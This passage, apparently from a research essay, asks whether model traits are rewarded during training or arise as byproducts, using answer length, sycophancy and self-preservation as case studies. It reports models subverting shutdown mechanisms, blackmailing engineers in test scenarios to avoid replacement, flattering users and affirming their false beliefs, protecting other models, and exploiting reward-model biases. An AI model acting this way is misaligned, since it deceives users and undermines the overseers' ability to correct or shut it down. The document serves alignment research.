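The fifth test is to find which examples taught the habit. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently a reward model ranked each pair of answers during training. Its confidence stayed close to zero for most pairs, which suggests that it learned little from them. In most of the pairs it ranked correctly with high confidence, people had preferred the longer answer. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher. A small number of easy pairs may therefore have taught the reward model to rely on length.

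This would help explain why balancing the data failed on RLCD, although it is only a correlation. The easy pairs might share some other property, such as a rejected answer so short that it was useless. A reward model could learn from such pairs to score useless answers low and still score long answers higher.

Changing the influence of individual pairs and retraining gives stronger evidence. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a method that calculates a new weight for each pair to make a reward model less biased. Length was the surface feature most strongly related to these weights, and pairs in which the preferred answer was longer tended to get less weight. But the correlation was only −0.23, so the difference in length accounted for about 5% of the variation in the weights. Reweighting by length alone still improved accuracy on hard comparisons, so length contributed to the bias.

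Training examples that cause a habit can also be hard to recognise, as the number sequences were in the subliminal learning experiments. If shared parameters link long answers to something else, such as a formal tone, the examples responsible for the length might not be long. Retraining without the suspected examples would show whether they affected answer length, but not which of their features were responsible.

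### Explaining the trait away in the prompt

Inoculation prompting, which two groups introduced in 2025, changes the prompts in the training data but not the answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversations. When they instead added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. Training with an instruction to use capitals produced a model that answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

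Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. Under the loss for predicting text, if the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1%, the push on the network's raw score for that word is proportional to 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 99%, the push is proportional to only 0.01. The capitals remain surprising, so the model still has to learn them.

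Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on a habit they had created themselves, so they knew its origin. They selected restaurant reviews so that those mentioning the ambience always had high ratings and the others always had low ones. A Llama model trained to predict the ratings learned to rely on this link and did badly on test reviews where it was reversed. Instructing the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambience prevented most of this loss in performance. Instructions about an unrelated feature, such as shoe size, worked much less well.

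If one trait disappears after inoculation while another survives, the model can learn one without the other. The trait that disappeared is not necessarily a byproduct. In the Spanish experiment, predicting Spanish words and predicting capital letters both lowered the loss, so both were rewarded traits relative to it, yet inoculation could remove either. Establishing which traits raised the score requires a different test.

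To apply this to answer length, developers could let the model answer ordinary prompts during reinforcement learning, then add "Write a very long answer" to each prompt before calculating the update. Wichers and colleagues propose this general procedure, but their experiments used only supervised fine-tuning. If the resulting model gave shorter answers that were just as accurate, the gain in accuracy would not require the added length.

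A negative result would be hard to interpret, because small changes in an instruction's wording can affect how well it works. In one experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same instruction with "Respond" in place of "Behave". In four of the five cases Wichers and colleagues examined, the more strongly an instruction produced the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it tended to work, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often fail to produce the behaviour, possibly because the untrained model refuses harmful requests. The model should comply more readily with a request for a long answer.

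A trait that seems to have disappeared may also return under other prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Without that instruction, the models behaved well in standard tests, but other system prompts, including harmless ones, brought out misaligned answers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back a trained trait more strongly when they produced internal activations similar to those during training. This evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen models. Still, a researcher who inoculates against long answers should test several kinds of prompt before concluding that the trait is gone.

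### A model with a known training history

Researchers can check such tests on models whose training they control. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model on invented documents that described a list of biases in reward models. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model also displayed others on the list, which it had never been trained to exploit.

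In this case, we know which biases training rewarded. The model had earned no reward for displaying the additional biases, so they were a byproduct of training it to exploit the others. Someone who saw only the finished model could easily have assumed that training had rewarded every bias it displayed.

The six tests would not be equally useful in this case. Scoring edited answers with the training signal could show whether a bias would earn reward, but not whether the model had produced it during training. Comparing checkpoints would show when the additional biases appeared. Searching the rewarded answers for them would find nothing, so the search would also have to cover the documents, which described the biases but did not reward the model for displaying them.

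Long answers could arise in a similar way in an ordinary model. Many web pages discuss how reward models and human raters favour long answers. A model that learned this in pretraining, and was then rewarded for pleasing raters in other ways, might write longer answers even if length did not affect its own reward model's scores. Nobody has shown that this happens, but a test of the reward model alone would not detect it.

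## Sycophancy: rewarded, inherited or carried along

Unlike answer length, sycophancy is more than one behaviour. Researchers use the word for affirming a user's false belief, flattering the user, and dropping a correct answer as soon as the user objects. These behaviours may have arisen in different ways, so an explanation of one may not hold for the others.

The reward may have favoured agreement itself. The model may instead have learned to agree during pretraining, or agreement may have come along with another trait that training strengthened, such as warmth.

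### Separating the behaviours

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophantic agreement as repeating a user's false claim when the model can give the correct answer. For example, a model might answer 6 when asked neutrally what 18 − 12 is, but answer 5 to a user who believes it is 5. Repeating a user's true claim counts as genuine agreement. Adding "You are brilliant" would be sycophantic praise, which can accompany a right or wrong answer.

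Sycophancy can also appear later in a conversation, when the user pushes back on a correct answer. The user writes something like "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model changes its answer. *BASIL* (2025) warns that such a change can be a rational update, because a user's message may contain evidence. An objection that offers neither a reason nor another answer contains very little evidence, so giving way to one is the clearest case of sycophancy.

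Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether agreement and praise share a mechanism. For each behaviour, they computed a direction in the activations, much like a persona vector, and added it while the model answered. In a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points, averaged across layers. It changed genuine agreement and praise by an average of at most 1.0 point each. The behaviours were less clearly separated in a Llama model, where the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

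These results make it unlikely that a single internal signal for pleasing the user produces both flattery and false agreement. They don't show that the two arose separately during training, since one reward could have strengthened both. In the early layers, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were also nearly identical (cosine about 0.99). Rewarding a model for agreeing with users who are right might therefore make it agree more with users who are wrong, although the experiment involved no training.

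Vennemeyer and colleagues did not treat giving in as a separate behaviour. According to *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), no earlier study had divided sycophantic agreement into subtypes.

### When the reward favours agreement

In 2023 Sharma and colleagues studied which qualities of an answer predict that people will prefer it. Shapira and colleagues report that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after Sharma's team controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. This result resembles a selection gradient for agreement, so unmeasured qualities could account for part of it.

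To test reward models for sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a false belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or an objection to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they instructed a model to endorse the user's mistake in 64 answers and correct it in another 64. Public reward models then scored all 128. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average, which Shapira and colleagues call a positive reward tilt. On the rest, the reward models generally favoured the correction.

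The two sets of answers may have differed in more than agreement. A model told to endorse a mistake might also write more warmly or confidently, and the reward model might be responding to the tone. Editing and rescoring the answers could show whether agreement itself raised the score.

Shapira and colleagues then checked whether the tilt predicts how selection affects sycophancy. They measured each prompt's tilt using answers from a different model, sorted the prompts by tilt, and applied best-of-N sampling. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive tilt and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative tilt.

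The tilt can also differ from what raters usually prefer. Suppose they compare each of ten agreeing answers with the same correction. They choose each of nine answers over the correction 60% of the time, but choose the tenth, which endorses something dangerous, only 1% of the time. On average, agreement wins 54% of the comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each of the nine answers scores about 0.41 points above the correction, and the tenth scores about 4.6 points below it. The average score for agreement is about 0.09 points lower than the score for the correction, so the tilt is negative.

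Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. Raters may like an answer that seems supportive even if they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the belief and not recognise it as a mistake. If shared beliefs matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that feedback from prompt writers produces more sycophantic models than feedback from independent raters. One could test this by giving both groups the same prompts and answers and training a separate reward model on each group's choices.

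### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT collect this kind of feedback, because the person who asked the question also rates the answer. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training included a new reward signal based on these ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

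OpenAI believes that the changes in the GPT-4o update together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. If so, agreement could raise the score under one signal and lower it under another, so the result depended on each signal's weight. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

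The episode is consistent with a reward for agreement, but OpenAI's update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's account doesn't report how the old and new reward signals scored answers that agreed with users compared with answers that corrected them. Users' ratings might have rewarded a friendly tone, with agreement as a byproduct. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model beforehand seemed to like it.

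### What base models already do

If a model was already sycophantic after pretraining, later rewards cannot explain how the sycophancy began. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it.

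In 2023 the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy and found almost none in the base models. *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size* reports that the base models davinci and davinci-002 agreed with the user 53.7% and 53.5% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean no tendency to agree. With a different prompt ending, suggested by a reader, the figures were 56.7% and 52.6%. Only some of OpenAI's later, instruction-tuned models clearly sided with users.

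The two teams may have tested different kinds of model. A commenter on the post pointed out that the model Perez and colleagues described as having no RLHF might already have been fine-tuned by Anthropic to imitate a polite, helpful assistant. If so, it was not a base model in the sense used here, and its sycophancy could have come from that fine-tuning.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models, including base models and their descendants after each later stage. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence claiming that a particular option was correct. Without the claim, a model has some lead for its own answer over the claimed one, measured as the difference between their log probabilities. The amount by which the claim reduces this lead is the "push":

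push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim.

The model switches to the claimed answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Counting changed answers can therefore mislead. Suppose a base model gives the correct option a probability of 60% and a wrong one 30%. Its lead is about 0.7, so a push of 1 changes its answer. If a trained model gives the same options 95% and 2%, its lead is about 3.9, and even a push of 2 doesn't change its answer. The claim influenced the trained model twice as much, but counting only changed answers makes that model look less sycophantic.

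Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable speaker. Later training changed how strong these effects were, but not which speakers the model deferred to more. But base models largely kept their answers when faced with a bare objection in conversation. Every trained version changed its answer more often than its base model did, even when the two had been equally certain of their answers.

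Deference to a claim in the prompt therefore seems to be inherited. The pretraining loss probably rewarded it, because text that follows an expert's statement usually agrees with that statement. Some of this deference is also sensible, since professors are more often right about their subject than strangers are.

Giving way seems to start later, but not necessarily with a reward for pleasing raters. In two of the model families, versions that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not yet through training on compared answers also gave way. Raters' preferences could have affected these versions only indirectly, for instance if a model trained on those preferences had written some of the example answers. If the examples showed assistants apologising and changing correct answers, giving way was a rewarded trait relative to the fine-tuning loss. It could also be a byproduct of learning an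 assistant's general manner. Searching the examples for such apologies would be a good first step towards finding out which.

Other results conflict with this timing. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Genadi's team in which small base models abandoned about half of their answers when challenged without a supporting argument, and one by Blank's team in which this behavior grew mainly during preference training. Some of the disagreement may come from the different methods researchers have used to hold conversations with base models, which have not been specifically trained to treat the next line of text as an objection to their own answer.

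### Agreement that comes with warmth

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether changing only their tone could make models agree more with users. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style, and fine-tuned five models on the result. They told GPT-4o to validate users' feelings but leave every factual detail unchanged, according to their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

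The warm models made more errors than the originals on all four sets of questions, from 4.9 percentage points more on trivia to 8.6 more on medicine. The gap was about 7 points when the user stated no belief and 11 points when the user stated a false one. Most of the 11 points therefore reflect a general loss of accuracy, and only about 4 reflect a stronger response to the user's mistake. The gap also widened, to 11.9 points, when the user expressed sadness without stating a false belief.

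Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored lower on one test. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0. In the most informative control, the researchers fine-tuned three models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than those of the originals.

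The training signal in this experiment was the loss from predicting the warm replies. If those replies never endorsed a false belief, the additional agreement was a byproduct of learning to predict them. But the rewriting may have introduced some agreement, such as an unearned "you're right", which training would then have rewarded directly. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a random sample of 50 of the 3,667 rewritten replies with the originals, which could easily miss a rare change.

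Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the conversations themselves caused much of the harm. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models on the original replies and on warm versions of them. The original replies did about as much harm as the warm ones. A DeepSeek model's accuracy on mathematics problems, for example, fell from 82% to 55% with the original replies and to 59% with the warm ones.

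This is a serious objection to blaming warmth for the general loss of accuracy, but it reveals little about sycophancy, because Shi's test left almost no room for warmth to increase it. The three models gave non-sycophantic answers only about 4–6% of the time before fine-tuning, and 2–4% of the time after training on either the original or the warm replies.

It is also unclear why cold replies did so little harm in the earlier study if the conversations were to blame. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and mostly different models, either of which could matter. Their experiments with prompts suggest that warmth sometimes reduces accuracy even without fine-tuning. When they instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm, its accuracy on trivia fell from 73% to 62%, although the same instruction improved a Llama model's mathematics.

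In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), nine of 13 models were more sycophantic when they role-played more agreeable characters, while GPT-OSS 20B tended to be less so. Many models evidently associate an agreeable manner with agreement before anyone fine-tunes them to be warm.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this association could come from human writing, because people often soften the truth to stay on good terms. Training for warmth would then produce agreement as a byproduct, because the model had already linked the two in pretraining, much as the rubber-duck style brought out a character's other habits. They also suggest that raters may have rewarded warmth over accuracy in earlier RLHF. Their experiment cannot establish this, because it trained models on example replies and used no reward model.

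### Why an average rise fits every explanation

A model's agreement with false beliefs might rise from, say, 21% to 27% during reinforcement learning for several reasons. The reward may favour agreement directly. Training may make the model more consistent in playing a deferential assistant, a character it learned from pretraining text. Or the reward may favour warmth, which also increases agreement because the two depend on some of the same parameters.

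Comparing prompts with positive and negative tilts can help. In the invented figures below, the reward favours agreement by one point on 35% of prompts and correction by one point on the other 65%. The second row uses the exact solution for penalised training with β = 1. The third assumes that agreement rises by the same amount on every prompt, as it might if the model became generally warmer or more deferential.

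| Rate of agreement | Prompts where agreement scores higher | Prompts where correction scores higher | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 5% | 21% |
| After training, following the tilt | 73% | 2% | 27% |
| After training, with a general shift | 56% | 11% | 27% |

Average agreement rises in the second row even though the reward favours correction on most prompts. The model rarely agreed on those prompts to begin with, so agreement could not fall much. If the reward for agreement is the whole explanation, agreement should decrease wherever the tilt is negative.

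Shapira and colleagues produced that decrease with best-of-N sampling, which leaves the network unchanged and so could not have revealed agreement that spreads through shared parameters. They also found that a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the model it started from, but they report that comparison only for all prompts together. Splitting it by tilt would be more informative, because a rise on the negative-tilt prompts could not have come from the reward on those prompts.

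Even such a rise would not identify warmth as the cause, because a model rewarded for agreeing on some prompts might start to agree on others, just as goblins spread beyond the Nerdy setting. A fall would also leave some uncertainty, since the tilt includes the effect of any warmth that usually accompanies agreement in the same answer.

### Different evidence for each behaviour

The evidence from base models is strong enough to show that reward cannot fully explain why models agree with beliefs stated in the prompt. Later training seems to have adjusted an existing tendency, and the reward models that Shapira's team tested would reduce it on more prompts than they would increase it. Warmth probably adds to the tendency in some models, but the size of its effect on sycophancy, separate from its effect on general accuracy, remains uncertain.

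A reward for agreement is a more plausible explanation for why models give way under pushback, since base models in Yao's study rarely did so. Shapira and colleagues also found that the reward tilted toward agreement slightly more often when the user objected than when the user only suggested an answer. But in at least two model families, the habit was already present after supervised fine-tuning, so the reward would have strengthened an existing habit.

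The evidence on excessive praise is the weakest of the three. Vennemeyer and colleagues added the compliments to their examples themselves, and they note that existing tests based on natural conversations mostly measure agreement. The withdrawn version of GPT-4o flattered its users, but OpenAI did not report how its reward signals scored the flattery. Compliments are easier to remove than agreement, because deleting "You are brilliant" leaves the rest of an answer intact. Until someone uses the training reward signals to score answers with and without compliments, it is too early to call praise a rewarded trait or a byproduct.

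## Self-preservation talk: five explanations

Language models sometimes write that they want to keep existing, and in some tests they have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Animals evolved a survival instinct because those without it left fewer offspring. Nothing in a language model's training obviously corresponds to that, though people readily take the models' behavior for the same kind of instinct.

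### Talk, reasoning and action

"Self-preservation" covers several behaviours that researchers measure in different ways. A model may state a wish to continue, for example by answering yes to "Do you want to continue existing?" It may reason about staying in operation, as when it writes in its working notes that a shutdown would stop it from submitting its answers. Or it may act to prevent a shutdown, for example by renaming the file that would shut down its machine.

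Each of these can occur without the others. A chatbot without tools can write about fearing death but can't rename a file. An agent (a model that can run commands) may rename the file to finish its work without mentioning death. Even a model that did all of these things would not have shown a goal of self-preservation unless it also protected itself in other situations, including some where it didn't need to survive to finish a task.

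### Five explanations and their predictions

| Explanation | What one should find |
|---|---|
| Raters or reward models favoured the talk | Adding a wish to continue raises an answer's score |
| The model learned it from human writing and stories about AI | The base model already shows it, and changing the pretraining text changes it |
| It came along with rewarded persistence at tasks | It grows with the reward for persistence, and may appear when no task is pending |
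| The model reasons that it must keep running to finish its task | It disappears once the task is complete |
| The test prompt invites it | It depends on the wording and on the options that the prompt allows |

These explanations can combine. For example, a model may have learned stories about machines that fight for their lives, but continue such a story only when a prompt resembles the story's opening.

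The five explanations also imply different training histories. If raters favoured self-preservation talk, it is a rewarded trait relative to the reward model's score. If the model learned it from stories, it is a rewarded trait relative to the pretraining loss. If it came along with persistence, it is a byproduct of the reward for finishing tasks. If the model works out afresh each time that it has to keep running, it needs no training in self-preservation. The prompt's influence is a fact about the test and doesn't show how the model acquired its response.

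### Rewards for the talk and against it

In 2022 Perez and colleagues tested whether models agreed with statements about themselves. According to *The state of AI consciousness research*, the models strongly endorsed statements such as "I am a moral patient" (a being whose interests matter morally). The tendency was weaker in base models than in models trained with RLHF.

These statements concern consciousness and moral status, so they are only indirect evidence about a wish to survive. Raters may have caused the increase after RLHF by rewarding such claims, or training may have strengthened a human-like character that the model had learned from pretraining text.

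By contrast, newer open models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families consistently denied being sentient in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026). Developers' rules may be one reason. In *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba point out that rules published in 2022 barred an AI from claiming to have preferences, feelings or opinions, and that later training has generally followed this principle. RLHF therefore has no fixed effect on such talk.

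Ishikawa and colleagues showed that a reward can increase or decrease self-preservation talk. They wrote 100 questions on topics such as the desire for self-preservation and the fear of death, and trained five small models on 90 of them. Each model wrote several answers to a question, and the model as it was before this training scored them for human-like expression. The researchers also trained each model with the sign of the reward reversed.

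They then asked a question they had held back, whether the model felt anxious that its existence would end. A Qwen model trained to be human-like said it did, and called awareness of mortality "a fundamental part of being human". The model trained with the reversed reward said it had no self that could feel anxious.

The human-like models still described themselves as AI when asked directly, so the remark about being human probably came from human writing. As with the Assistant character, the reward may explain why the model expressed a feeling, while the pretraining text explains how it expressed that feeling.

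Ishikawa and colleagues designed their reward to encourage such expressions, so their experiment does not show that ordinary reward models favour them. One could test whether they do by adding "I would rather keep running" to an answer about shutdown and rescoring it with the reward model used in training, but none of these studies did.

### Adding and removing text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining text about AI affects how a model behaves. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from text filtered to remove most material about AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. The last two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced dilemmas and behaved badly for one model and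 well for the other.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions, each describing a dilemma and offering two actions. The misaligned action typically gave the AI some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Pretraining text | Questions that the invented documents were based on | Other questions |
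|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Every question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The scores of 45% and 51% are close to that, so they are weak evidence that the models were inclined towards misaligned actions. The drops to 31% and 9% are much harder to attribute to guessing. They show that text about AI affects these choices, and that good examples had a larger effect than removing most of the text.

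However, the scores combine self-preservation with deception, sycophancy and other topics, so they do not show how much a wish to survive depends on such text. The models still differed after identical post-training, though not always in the expected direction.

Anthropic gives a similar explanation for blackmail by AI models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes fictional scenarios, published by Anthropic in 2025, in which models from several developers sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid shutdown. In a statement quoted by Gulf News in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company attributed the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as "evil and interested in self-preservation". Anthropic added that its post-training at the time "wasn't making it worse", which would be evidence against the idea that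 post-training rewarded blackmail.

Some support for this explanation comes from successful remedies. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that fictional stories about admirable AIs improved Claude's behaviour in tests that did not resemble the stories. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues substantially reduced misaligned actions of this kind by first training models on documents about their intended principles. But a remedy can work regardless of what caused the problem, just as a length penalty shortens answers regardless of why they were long. Tice's filtering experiment is better evidence about the cause of the behaviour because it removed the suspected cause.

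Human writing might also explain why models protect one another. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human concern for others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents, but both suggestions are still hypotheses. A model trying to finish its own task would have no obvious reason to protect another one.

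### Preferences that came with claims of consciousness

In 2026 Chua, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on text containing claims of consciousness. According to a summary by Ishikawa and colleagues, the models then expressed sadness about shutdown, dislike of having their reasoning monitored, and a desire for autonomy and lasting memory. None of these preferences appeared explicitly in the fine-tuning text. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

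The sadness about shutdown was probably a byproduct of training the model to claim consciousness. The model could not have learned it directly from the fine-tuning examples, since it did not occur in them. More likely, the parameters already contained a link between the two, like the one between the rubber-duck style and the advice to let friendships lapse. People and fictional robots that describe themselves as conscious usually want to go on living, so a model could have learned this association from pretraining text. One could test this by pretraining a model without stories about such people and robots, then repeating the fine-tuning.

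If survival talk is commonly linked to a rewarded trait, rewarding that trait could increase survival talk without scoring it directly. For instance, raters might prefer a character with a rich inner life, and the model might then express a wish to continue because it associates that wish with having an inner life.

### An unfinished task

Palisade Research tested how models act in shutdown experiments that it first reported in 2025. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, describe more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. How often they did so depended on the model and on the wording and placement of the instructions.

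In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined the reasons with a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to request mathematics problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut down the machine, so complying would prevent the model from submitting its answers. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

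| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Statement that the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus notice that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown only after the task is complete | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including the model's attempts to save its work, so the low figure in the first row does not mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown 93% of the time. When the model did not comply despite a warning, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the main task or keeping its progress.

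The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in tests of 500 runs each. Palisade had tried its own clearer instructions, but they did not eliminate resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their test and found that it worked less well than their own, so seemingly small differences in wording mattered.

The model complied fully when it faced replacement, where a desire to survive for its own sake should have been most visible. This does not rule out such a desire, because a clear instruction could have outweighed it. The last row is more informative because resistance disappeared once no task remained, even without the wording about priority. We would expect this if the model had reasoned that it needed to keep running to submit its answers. Google DeepMind allows that a mild preference for survival may exist, but considers this test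 too sensitive to wording to measure it.

### What the prompt allows

The shutdown notice may also have looked like a puzzle. When Gemini received no warning and failed to comply, it raised the possibility that the notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of runs. With a warning, it failed less often, but it raised that possibility in 89% of the failures.

The blackmail scenarios steered models in another way. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic designed one for Claude Opus 4 so that the model's only real options were to accept replacement or attempt blackmail. Restricting the options can make a rare choice much more common. Suppose that a model free to do anything would protest politely 95% of the time, attempt blackmail 3% of the time and accept replacement 2% of the time. If the scenario rules out protest and the other two options keep their proportions, the model will attempt blackmail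 60% of the time.

This may explain the choice of blackmail, but it does not fully explain why the model opposed its replacement. Anthropic's safety report described Claude Opus 4 as generally preferring to preserve itself by ethical means when they were available.

Later Claude models have done much better on this test, with every model since Haiku 4.5 scoring zero, according to The Next Web (2026). The improvement is real, but a change limited to this kind of scenario could produce the same score. Anthropic found that training on prompts very similar to the test reduced blackmail considerably without improving performance on a separate alignment assessment. Its later interventions also improved results on other tests, although a follow-up audit by Anthropic still found concerning behaviour in other simulated settings.

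### Whether selection produces a drive to survive

Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will tend to make AI systems selfish. AI systems meet the conditions Lewontin proposed for natural selection, because they vary, some are more successful than others, and later systems inherit features of the successful ones.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that selfishness does not follow from these conditions. Dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many meek and obedient breeds because people prevented aggressive dogs from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich think that selection reliably favours selfish drives when it is blind and creatures control their own reproduction. So far, people decide which AI systems to develop and release. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems could evolve a drive to survive if the systems began to copy themselves and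 compete without human supervision.

Their argument concerns successive AI systems, but one can extend it to the training of a single model. Training makes high-scoring answers more probable, whether or not the model that wrote them stays in use, so it does not reward survival directly. It could still reward staying in operation indirectly, if an agent that works around interruptions finishes more of its training tasks.

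The argument also allows for byproducts. Boudry and Friederich mention that crop breeding sometimes went wrong because breeders did not understand genes, and that some potato varieties became poisonous. Breeders controlled which plants reproduced, but not every trait that came with the ones they chose. Developers could likewise reward persistence and get resistance to shutdown as a byproduct.

Boudry and Friederich set aside Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that AI systems will tend to protect themselves unless their designers prevent it, because self-preservation helps with almost any goal. This argument doesn't depend on selection for survival. The goal of submitting ten answers gives a system a reason to keep running until it has submitted them, but not afterwards. The two arguments could both be correct, because Boudry and Friederich discuss survival as an end in itself and Omohundro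 discusses it as a means.

Readers of Google DeepMind's post disagreed about what its results mean for Omohundro's argument. One commenter thought the clearer instructions had merely outweighed the model's reasons to keep running, and he expected such reasoning to become stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. Someone replied that the model's reasoning about the particular task was enough to explain the results, without a general tendency towards self-preservation that training might create.

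The disagreement is over whether training can turn reasoning about particular tasks into a standing habit. One could test this by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding only one for persisting through interruptions, and then asking both to shut down when they have no task to finish. If only the copy rewarded for persistence resisted, its resistance would be a byproduct of that reward.

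### Which explanations have lost ground

The claim that raters generally favour survival talk looks weak, since many newer models deny having feelings, though it could be true of a particular reward model. A general habit of persistence also fits poorly with Gemini's compliance after it had finished its task. However, this explanation remains largely untested because none of these experiments varied how much training rewarded persistence.

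Text about AI has the best experimental support as an influence on models' choices in written dilemmas. Reasoning about an unfinished task explains the shutdown test results more convincingly. The prompt matters in both settings but cannot be the whole explanation, because different models respond differently to the same prompt.

### From talk to action

A finding about what a model says about shutdown may not apply to what it does, because training can score the two separately. A reward model for conversations scores what the model writes about shutdown, while a reward for agents may depend only on whether they complete their tasks. Researchers can learn how strongly rewarding one changes the other only by measuring it.

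Models' talk about shutdown may be only weakly connected to their behavior. Chua's models expressed sadness about shutdown but remained cooperative and helpful on practical tasks. A model that has learned to deny having feelings could still interfere with a shutdown to finish some mathematics problems. Tice's models only chose between written descriptions of actions, and the paper warns that its scores measure propensities rather than execution.

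Ishikawa's pairs of models would allow a more direct test. The two models in each pair had opposite rewards for human-like expression, so researchers could give both the same shutdown test and compare their actions. However, the largest model has only 8 billion parameters and might comply only because it could not find a way to resist.

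## Do byproducts fade sooner than rewarded dispositions?

If a model resisted shutdown only as a byproduct of a reward for persistence, its developers might hope that the resistance would disappear with further training. An appealing argument for expecting this is that reward maintains a rewarded trait but nothing maintains a byproduct, so further training should weaken the byproduct first.

Something similar happens in evolution. Fish in dark caves have often lost their eyes, partly because mutations that damage their eyes no longer put them at a disadvantage. But extending this to networks is an inference, and the comparison is weak because a network has no steady supply of mutations. Its parameters change only during training, so a disposition can fade only if later training alters the parameters behind it.

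### When the reward stops

Removing a reward is different from penalising a trait. In the earlier example, a reward for detail raised the share of detailed answers from 50% to 80% and the share of flattering ones from 50% to 68%. Suppose developers replace it with a reward that gives every answer the same score. If they penalise departures from the newly trained model, the exact solution keeps both the rewarded trait and the byproduct at their new rates. If they penalise departures from the original base policy, both return to 50%.

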